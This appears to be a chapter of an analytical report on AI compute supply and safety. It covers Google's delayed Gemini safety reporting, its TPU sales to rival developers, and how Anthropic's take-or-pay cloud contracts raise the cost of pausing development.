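### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reporting in 2023, at the White House and under a code agreed by the G7 countries, and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

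On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental" and that the card would come with the full launch. But Google had already opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and had written on social media that it wanted to do so "asap", according to TIME.

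Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a full technical report only once per model family, after general release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, warned on X that this might leave out specialised versions of a model, which can behave quite differently from the original. Bankston called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its tests before release. Google called any claim that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

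On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results. The model had made significant progress in areas such as hacking, but Google concluded that it had not become dangerous. The update mentioned outside testers without naming them. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, called a protest for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, according to its timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked it to set a fixed timetable for safety reports, name outside testers, and define deployment as the moment the public can use a model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

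Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Google later admitted to TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model.

The price of compute explains very little of this delay. If Google had finished its tests by 25 March, as it maintained, it only had to write them up, which takes people and legal review but hardly any accelerators. If it had not, a decade of cheap chips had not enabled it to finish testing its best model before release. OpenAI, which had no chip of its own at the time, also took 22 days to publish the safety report for its Deep Research tool after releasing it in February 2025.

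The episode is a better measure of Google's openness than of its safety. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted at the time that without a model card nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done any safety tests. The later pages suggest it had done a fair number.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google documented its next big release, Gemini 3 Pro, more promptly. The model came out on 18 November 2025, and its model card has the same date on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that month, covers tests for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and machine-learning research. Its coverage of misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is more exploratory. Google had not published a separate framework report on the day Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

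Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the next generation in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026, describing it as "rolling out soon". Google published its safety account, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October. Those 13 days are counted from the announcement rather than the release, so they can't be compared with the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It has separate sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers loss of control and whether the model cheats on tasks or deliberately underperforms on tests. Google found that the model had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. Although Google wrote the report, it gives outsiders far more information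 to challenge than they had in April 2025.

Google also released its strongest model of the autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon, in steps. It announced the model on 28 October and advertised its cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), then opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The 13-day delay gave some time to find problems before a model with strong hacking skills reached everybody, though companies also stagger releases for commercial reasons.

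### Relief or acceleration

One interpretation is that cheap compute relieved the pressure on Google, which could afford large evaluations and long reports because it did not have to buy every accelerator at Nvidia's price. The timing partly fits this. Ironwood, which nearly closed the gap with Nvidia, reached customers in late 2025, about when Google's reporting improved.

Google had already owned TPUs for a decade when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, so owning them cannot by itself explain why its safety reporting was poor in March 2025 and better that November. Between those dates Google also faced critical press coverage, a protest and a letter from 60 lawmakers. Google had another reason to produce the Gemini 4 reports. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, required safety reports from large developers when they released new frontier models.

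The other reading is that cheap compute sped Google up. A company that can train and serve models cheaply will train more of them, and each one needs testing. Google DeepMind lists at least a dozen model cards dated between November 2025 and August 2026, several of them for minor or specialised versions. Patel and colleagues describe Google's ability to complete very large training runs as an advantage OpenAI lacked at the time. Bankston blamed the missing card on companies rushing to dominate the field, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said the pressure to be first had grown across the industry, but neither mentioned chips.

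Google's speed could come from its chips or from the competition the whole industry faced, since developers without their own chips were rushing too. Meta's model card for Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, was about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

Google's advantage might also have affected safety at other companies. In the race model, a discount for the stronger player can lead the weaker one to cut back on safety. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "rough vibes" ahead as Gemini gained ground in late 2025. That is the kind of pressure the model describes, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI reduced its precautions.

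Google has never directly said whether its chips made it more or less careful, and its critics have rarely asked. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who signed the lawmakers' letter, came closest when he asked how much of Google's investment in AI went into public safety and how much into "huge computing power". Google's replies dealt with whether it had tested the model and kept its promises. Google does not publish the share of its TPUs that its safety teams use, so outsiders cannot check whether that share rose as the chips got cheaper.

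## Google sells TPUs to its rivals

From 2018 until 2025, Google let outsiders use TPUs almost entirely by renting them out in its own cloud. It then began promising customers gigawatts of TPU capacity, and its largest TPU customers train models that compete with Gemini.

### From renting to selling

In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. Google Cloud (2025) expected the deal to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* put its value at "tens of billions of dollars".

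Anthropic expanded the deal in April 2026 by "multiple gigawatts" starting in 2027. Google Cloud (2026) said that part of this would come through its own services and part as TPUs supplied through Broadcom, the company that helps Google turn its designs into chips. Broadcom gave a figure of about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing, on top of the gigawatt for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity*. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reports that Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, in a deal that includes five gigawatts over five years.

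Meta's agreement is less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026) relays a February report, based on anonymous sources, that Meta would rent TPUs to train and run its next language models. The companies were also discussing a purchase of millions of TPUs for Meta's own data centres, but had not agreed on it.

Google first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent Alphabet, disclosed this in July without naming the customers, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Thomas Kurian, head of Google's cloud business, later named Anthropic as one company that buys TPU systems for its own sites, IEEE ComSoc reports.

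Two partners are meant to bring TPUs to customers Google doesn't serve directly. In May, Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced a new cloud company that will rent out TPUs, with 500 megawatts of capacity due in 2027 (announcement reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Blackstone Announces Joint Venture with Google to Create New TPU Cloud* (2026)). On 27 October, Oracle (2026) announced that its cloud would offer TPUs too. Oracle plans to start in 2027 and calls itself the first hyperscaler other than Google to offer them. The companies have not disclosed capacity or prices, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

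The same day, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported OpenAI's plan, citing one unnamed person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also relied on one unnamed person, and both companies declined to comment. OpenAI had been renting TPUs since 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). The investor Michael Parekh points out on his blog that OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its frontier models to TPUs (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). The job ad makes the plan more believable, although a company that only rents TPUs would need such an engineer too.

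| Customer or partner | Confirmed by a company | Reported only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 1 million TPUs; well over 1 GW in 2026; about 3.5 GW more from 2027 through Broadcom | Google's guarantees of leases and debt |
| Meta | No terms | Multibillion-dollar rental; talks about buying millions of TPUs |
| Blackstone | $5 billion of equity; 500 MW in 2027 | $25 billion including borrowed money |
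| Oracle | TPUs in its cloud from 2027 | Oracle buys the chips, for large customers it shares with Google |
| OpenAI | No terms | Plan to buy TPUs |

Alphabet expects to record the large majority of its revenue from TPU supply agreements in 2027, so most of the confirmed TPUs had not reached customers by the end of 2026.

### What Google gains from a sale

Google's most obvious gain from selling TPUs is profit. IEEE ComSoc quotes Morgan Stanley estimates from August 2026 that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in late 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028, at a gross margin of 30%. The 2027 sales would bring in $84 billion, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. Google would keep nearly $8 billion per gigawatt after paying for the hardware. At that margin, buyers would pay about 1.4 times what the systems cost Google, while Nvidia's customers pay about four times production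 cost because its margin is 75%.

Lowering unit costs was a good reason for Google to sell TPUs when it made few of them, but at its current scale the profit on the sales matters much more. The previous section assumed that a TPU generation costs Google $2 billion to design, or $2,000 a chip if it makes a million. If Google sells a second million to outsiders, the design cost falls to $1,000 a chip, which saves Google $1 billion on the million it keeps. The profit on the million it sells would be around eight times that saving.

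Google could also use the cash from TPU sales. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative. Parekh reports that the shares fell more than 10% after the results, although cloud revenue had doubled and Alphabet called TPU sales a meaningful contributor to that growth. A customer that houses the TPU systems it buys also pays for the building and electricity, which Google would otherwise have to provide.

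How much Google gives up by selling a TPU depends on what is scarce. Patel and colleagues reported in late 2025 that Google had enough chips but too few buildings with power. In that case, a TPU in a customer's data centre takes nothing from Google's own researchers. But if chips are short because TSMC or the memory makers can't keep up, every TPU sold is one that Google can't use. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has blamed part of the shortage on "a few suppliers of a few key components", which suggests that by 2026 chips were scarce too.

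Google also took on some of its customers' risk. Fluidstack, a young data-centre company, is helping to deliver TPUs to Anthropic. The Information reported in spring 2026 that Google had guaranteed billions of dollars of leases and debt tied to the data centres. If the companies can't pay, the landlords and lenders can turn to Google. Google was also discussing companies that would be created to borrow money, buy TPUs and lease them to customers.

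Google already holds shares in Anthropic, and these guarantees give it a stake in the company's growth beyond the price of the chips. Because of them, Google could lose money if Anthropic stopped growing for any reason, including a long pause for safety. Google therefore has less reason to welcome a rival's caution than a supplier that has already been paid would have.

### Researchers in the queue

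Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Google's AI researchers, including teams at Google DeepMind, were competing for computing capacity that Google was also selling to Anthropic and Meta. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, Google did not dispute this and replied that the whole industry was short of compute. Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, blamed a system in which managers' seniority decides who gets chips. Google's contracts with outside customers are harder to override than requests from its own researchers.

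The article links the shortage to researchers leaving for startups, including Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked at DeepMind for many years. That evidence is weak, since startups also offer researchers shares and independence.

The summary doesn't mention safety researchers. Whether they fared better or worse than others probably depends on their work. The tests in Google's Frontier Safety Framework must be finished before a model is released, so a manager who wants a release has a reason to find compute for them. No release depends on open-ended research, such as how to detect a model's hidden goals, so it would be easier to put off. By Etzioni's description, the problem is worse for safety teams with junior managers. In Gan's allocation model, the pace of safety research depends on its share of compute, so a smaller total would do no harm if that share didn't fall, but no one outside Google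 can see whether it fell.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that Google's "first priority" in allocating TPUs was to keep what it needed to compete in developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He also said that Google was steering customers who wanted raw computing capacity towards their own data centres or partners' sites such as Blackstone's (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). In October he said that DeepMind's research had first claim on compute, ahead of the cloud business, and that Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" as a result (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*).

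Both accounts can be true. Google was training Gemini 4 in July, and a very large training run can get chips before everyone else at DeepMind. Pichai also said that the 2026 supply reflected choices he made in 2024, well before the first big sale to Anthropic. But he gave no figures for the compute assigned to research or the revenue forgone, and he was speaking a few months after an embarrassing story about the queue.

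### Does a supplier race less?

Selling TPUs to rivals might give Google less reason to rush its own models. Google would earn money when Anthropic or OpenAI does well, so it would lose less by coming second.

The race model of Jensen and colleagues can express this with one extra term. Suppose that when a rival wins the prize, a fraction m of it comes back to Google through chip sales and shares. Google's expected payoff becomes:

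u = σ · [q + m · (1 − q)] − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X_s + X_p)

σ is still the chance that nobody causes a disaster, q is Google's chance of winning, d is Google's loss if a disaster happens, and the last term is its spending on compute. An extra percentage point of q used to be worth σ × 0.01 to Google. It is now worth σ × 0.01 × (1 − m), because Google receives m of the prize even if it loses.

If a winning rival spent half its income on TPUs (an invented figure) and Google kept 30% of that, m would be 0.15 and Google's reward for pulling ahead would fall by 15%. If Google also had an even chance of winning, and a disaster meant a loss equal to half the prize, the amount it stood to lose from a disaster would rise slightly, from 1 to 1.075. Both changes push Google towards safety, but neither is large. If Google owned shares in the rival, m would be higher.

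The result depends on how the rival pays. Only income that grows with the rival's success counts towards m. A fixed payment arrives whether Google comes first or last, so it doesn't make coming last more attractive. Much of what Anthropic has promised to pay is fixed, as the next section explains, but the 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom depend on Anthropic's continued commercial performance.

The opposite prediction is that the sales speed up every developer. With more TPUs, buyers can train larger models and release them sooner, and both Google and the developers who bought none have to respond. Buyers can also make Nvidia and Google compete on price, which makes compute cheaper for all developers. In the race model, cheaper compute for all makes disaster more likely when the safety tax is high and less likely when it is low.

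It is hard to say how much Google's TPU sales add to the total supply of compute. TPUs and GPUs are made at the same foundry and use the same kind of memory, so in a shortage some of the TPUs that Google sells replace GPUs that Nvidia would have sold.

Both predictions could be true, since Google could slow down a little while its customers speed up a lot. But they can be tested separately. If selling TPUs makes Google less hurried, it should delay its own models to fill customers' orders when chips are short, and its testing periods should lengthen as TPU income rises. If selling speeds up the field, the buyers should train bigger models after deliveries and release them faster than comparable developers who bought no TPUs.

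Google's behavior in late 2026 is mild evidence against the first prediction. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later, so it didn't seem content to come second. The longer record is less clear, because the gap between new generations grew from almost eight months (Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro) to more than ten (Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon). But Pichai had said that the new generation needed much larger base models, which take longer to train regardless of what a company earns from its chips.

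Google's allocation of chips is better evidence of whether it cares which AI developer wins, because it had to choose between customers and its own models. By Pichai's account, Google gave up revenue to keep DeepMind supplied in a year when customers would have bought all the compute it had. A seller indifferent to who wins wouldn't do that. But Google also promised Anthropic several gigawatts for the following years, so it didn't give its own models absolute priority.

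Google has another reason to want the best model for itself. 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (2026), a Chinese report on Pichai's October remarks, says that four weeks after the release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's engineers were submitting 30% more code, and the share they had to reverse had fallen by about a third. (The model had not been publicly announced four weeks before his remarks, so he was probably counting from its release inside Google.) If a better model makes Google's own engineers faster, being first benefits Google beyond the customers it attracts, and income from a rival's success doesn't replace that benefit.

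The second prediction can't be checked yet. By Morgan Stanley's estimate, Google sold 0.3 gigawatts of systems in the second half of 2026, less than a tenth of the bank's estimate for 2027. Anthropic received about a gigawatt of capacity through Google's cloud in 2026, but it was also adding chips from Amazon and Nvidia, and its releases can't be traced to any one supplier. The comparison will be more informative in late 2027 if some frontier developers still buy no TPUs.

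### Could Google cut off a rival?

The money a supplier would lose usually deters it from cutting off a rival. By Morgan Stanley's figures, turning away a gigawatt of TPU orders would cost Google nearly $8 billion in gross profit, so it would do this only if the damage to the rival were worth more to it.

In a shortage, this restraint almost disappears. If another buyer or DeepMind is waiting for the same chips, Google loses little by refusing one customer. Pichai said in October that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity for 2027, so Google could turn a competitor away and give the queue as its only reason. Giving DeepMind first claim on the chips already has some of this effect, whatever its purpose.

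Existing customers have more protection than new ones. Anthropic has multi-year contracts, and part of its supply comes through Broadcom, which has its own interest in delivering. If Google cut off Anthropic's supply, it would also reduce the value of its stake in the company, and it might have to pay out on its guarantees for Fluidstack's sites. Meta had not reported any such tie to Google, but, like OpenAI, it buys very large quantities of GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

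Chips that a customer has bought and installed are the hardest to take back. Google could still make them less useful, because it writes the TPU compiler and had kept the code private as of late 2025. A rival that received new features six months after DeepMind would fall behind even with working chips. No one has reported Google doing this, and doing so would scare off other customers it is trying to win.

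Google also knows roughly how many TPUs each rival will have, and when, while the rivals don't know how many DeepMind will use. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this could encourage restraint at Google, because a firm that can see a competitor's progress has less reason to fear a secret lead. The rivals, though, have as much reason to worry as before.

Most of the cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators have so far stayed with Nvidia. In spring 2026, executives of CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon. Nebius's chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said that Nvidia accounted for 99% of the demand and that the few customers who asked about TPUs were often former Google employees. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave argued that GPUs remained the safer investment because even the biggest TPU users, including Google, were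 among the largest buyers of GPUs. Nvidia is the main supplier of all three companies and a major investor in them, so their preference isn't based only on the TPU's merits. Google was still courting such providers in July, according to *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026).

Their reluctance limits the harm Google can do through foreclosure, because a developer that Google turns away can rent GPUs from many companies. But it also leaves a developer that has already fitted its software to TPUs with few places to rent them outside Google's cloud, and fewer still until Oracle and the Blackstone venture start renting them out in 2027. Both will depend on Google for the chips.

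## Anthropic buys chips from its competitors

Anthropic is the biggest confirmed outside customer for Google's TPUs, but it also runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Google and Amazon sell it compute, own shares in it and compete with it. The terms of these deals were mostly secret until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus American law requires before a public share sale. It amended the filing twice in November. Outsiders can now estimate what it would cost Anthropic to stop.

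### One supplier after another

In late 2022, Google reportedly paid about $300 million for a stake in Anthropic, which announced in February 2023 that Google would build clusters of TPUs and GPUs for it. That September, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips. A second investment in November 2024 brought Amazon's total to $8 billion.

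Nvidia was supplying Anthropic long before it became a shareholder. In November 2025 it committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft committed up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute, all on Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, because it owns xAI, which develops the Grok models.

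Buying from several suppliers keeps any one of them from having too much leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic has written software that decides which work runs on which chip in which cloud, and says this took years of significant investment. But each kind of chip needs its own low-level code and testing. In 2025, faults on some of these chips made Claude's answers worse, as a later section describes.

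### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon started designing chips after it bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup, in 2015 for a reported $350 million. Annapurna first worked on chips that handle networking and storage inside Amazon's servers. Amazon announced Inferentia, a chip for running AI models, in 2018 and Trainium, a chip for training them, in December 2020. Customers could first rent Trainium in October 2022, more than four years after Google opened its TPUs to cloud customers. Few large AI developers adopted the first version, because Nvidia's chips were faster and had much better software.

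Trainium2 reached customers in December 2024. Each chip has about a quarter of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB200, and Amazon sold it on price, claiming 30 to 40% more performance per dollar than the GPU servers Amazon offered at the time. Trainium3 followed a year later and is about twice as fast as Trainium2.

Anthropic is the biggest user of Trainium2. In December 2024 Amazon announced Project Rainier, a cluster for training Claude, and switched it on in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in several data centres. The best-known site, a campus in Indiana, cost $11 billion. Amazon expected Anthropic to be using more than a million of the chips by the end of 2025, including those used to run Claude for users. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years in return for up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according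 to the investment firm InterCapital.

Anthropic also helps design the chips. When it took Amazon's second investment, it said its engineers were working with Annapurna on future generations of Trainium. They write kernels, the small programs that control the chip's arithmetic directly, and contribute to Neuron, Amazon's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that Anthropic had so much influence on Trainium's design that only Google DeepMind had a closer fit between its models and its chips.

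Anthropic therefore gets one of the main benefits of vertical integration while Amazon pays the fixed cost of designing the chip. But Amazon owns the chip and can rent it to anyone. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, so chips that Anthropic's engineers helped improve will also run its main rival's models.

### Suppliers with shares

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested a total of over $20 billion in the two AI developers.

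The staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of this money on the investor's cloud, and much of the investment therefore returned to the investor as revenue. The staff also noted that the cloud companies had access to sensitive information, and warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch providers, both because of the contracts and because of the technical work involved.

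The report has limits as evidence. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and the public version left out most of the commercial terms. The two Republican commissioners supported publication but dissented in part.

The contracts have grown a great deal since then. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms in the prospectus. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion in April and may provide up to $15 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. Even if both investors paid in full, their money would cover only about 25% of the Google commitment and 18% of the Amazon commitment, and customers would have to pay for the rest.

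The extra financing also has conditions. Google can defer money tied to revenue targets, and Amazon releases its money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets so far, but a pause long enough to hurt revenue could delay Google's money when Anthropic needed it.

Neither Amazon nor Google can control Anthropic by voting its shares. Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99% (each can waive its own cap), and strategic partners' shares mostly carry no votes. The two companies' influence comes from what they supply. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies". The first warning roughly matches what Google's chief executive said in October about giving DeepMind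 first claim on compute.

### How much Anthropic owes

Published totals for Anthropic's compute bill range from $276 billion to $900 billion. They differ mostly because they count different kinds of promise.

Anthropic's firmest spending commitments total $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). This is the sum of its minimum spending with Google until July 2033, Amazon until April 2036 and Microsoft until June 2033. The Microsoft minimum is $44.9 billion. These are take-or-pay commitments. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some exceptions. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

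Forlini's $567 billion is the sum of $417 billion in commitments to various providers and $150 billion for extra TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, the top of Anthropic's estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion. The date she gives for the $417 billion, 31 December 2025, is more likely an accounting date than the date of a deal, because Anthropic signed the Microsoft contract in November 2025, the Google and Amazon contracts in the spring of 2026 and the SpaceX deals after that. The extra TPU capacity is a plan, and its final cost depends on prices, deployment and how much capacity arrives. Anthropic left it out of its table of contractual commitments.

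*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. The leases are part of Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners build and run data centres for Anthropic and lease it the chips. The rent totals $125.2 billion over five years. Adding that and the top TPU estimate to $475 billion gives almost exactly $750 billion, so Kahn's upper figure probably includes both. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) both put the October total at about $800 billion.

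The highest figures come from the November amendments and include purchase commitments and leases of every kind. The total was $895.4 billion in the first amendment (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and $900.9 billion in the second (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). It is unclear from accounts of the amendments whether these totals include the TPU estimate.

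A good deal of the $895.4 billion may never come due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that $213.8 billion of it either comes with a right to terminate or depends on conditions, such as the supplier securing financing or a building. One example is a $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda, which lapses if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its site.

The $120.5 billion for the SpaceX deals is a maximum, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The $213.8 billion probably doesn't include these deals, since Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of it by September 2027, and SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered everything.

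| Reported total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, owed regardless of use |
| $567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus up to $150 billion of TPU capacity planned for 2028–2031 |
| $750–800 billion | October totals that include chip leases |
| $895–901 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in November, including about $214 billion that is conditional or can be cancelled |

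According to the second amendment, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Payments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

Much of that revenue could also disappear quickly. About 80% of it in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave at short notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic told investors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. Growth could also fall short if Anthropic chose to pause.

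### What it costs to stop

SpaceX's prospectus recorded an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic left that capacity idle for twelve days, about the length of OpenAI's pause in September 2026, it would pay 1.25 × 12/30, or $0.5 billion, for the idle time. At the newer rate of $3.1 billion a month, it would pay $1.2 billion.

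Anthropic would have to pay this $0.5 billion whether it paused or not, though, so the bill alone isn't the cost of pausing. The cost is the value of the work the chips would have done, minus whatever the developer saves or earns by not doing it:

cost of a pause = v − s

Suppose twelve days of training on these chips is worth $0.6 billion to the developer (an invented figure). If the developer rents by the day, a twelve-day pause saves it $0.5 billion in rent, so the pause costs it $0.1 billion. If it has a take-or-pay contract, it still owes the rent, so the same pause costs it $0.6 billion. The contract raises the cost of pausing by the amount of rent the developer can no longer avoid.

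The same formula applies to owners. An owner that rents out its idle chips at the market price does as well as the developer that rents by the day, while an owner with idle captive chips saves only some electricity. Owners and developers with take-or-pay contracts can both reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers instead. The table includes an assumed $0.3 billion in customer payments for this.

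| How the developer holds its chips | Saved or earned (s) | Cost of twelve days |
|---|---|---|
| Rented by the day | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Take-or-pay, left idle | 0 | $0.6 billion |
| Take-or-pay, moved to inference | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Owned, rented to outsiders | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Owned and captive, left idle | almost 0 | almost $0.6 billion |

In practice, few customers want a gigawatt for twelve days, so even a cloud company would struggle to rent out its idle machines during a short pause. Moving the chips to inference is more realistic. Anthropic has said that demand exceeded its compute in the past. Under those conditions, a pause in training could even increase its income until rivals released better models, because the chips would serve customers who had been waiting.

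A pause would idle more or fewer of Anthropic's chips depending on what work it stopped. Less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing, and most of the rest went to research and development. Over the next year, Anthropic is due to pay $2.3 billion for every twelve days of compute, so stopping all research for twelve days would idle at least $1.5 billion worth. A pause limited to the largest training run would idle much less, and safety researchers could use some of the chips.

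Anthropic could afford this, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. A long halt would be harder to afford. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would roughly match the first year's compute bills. But from October 2027 to the end of 2030, those bills average about $117 billion a year, $49 billion more than the revenue, and Anthropic would also have to pay salaries. It could cancel some of the contracts but not the largest ones.

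*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, has also offered to lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe $64.6 billion. Because the debt keeps growing, a pause in Anthropic's work would make it harder to repay.

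Developers that might need to pause still sign such contracts, mostly because flexible capacity costs more. Anthropic says its short-term compute costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and attributed its $567 million operating loss to that spending and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

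Suppose the premium for paying only for the days used is 30%, another invented figure. Paying 1.3 for each day of use then costs less than paying 1 for every day of the year only if the developer is idle for more than 1 − 1/1.3, or 23%, of the year, which is 84 days. A developer that expects to pause for two weeks would therefore choose the long contract on cost alone, and would then have to pay for idle chips during the pause.

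Even flexible contracts, such as the SpaceX deals, give Anthropic few options. Because cancelling takes 90 days' notice, Anthropic would save nothing by pausing for twelve days. If it cancelled, it would pay about $9.3 billion for the notice period at the full rate, and SpaceX could then give the chips to xAI or anyone else. SpaceX can also cancel, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that it could do so several months before most of the replacement capacity is due.

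### The end of the promise to pause

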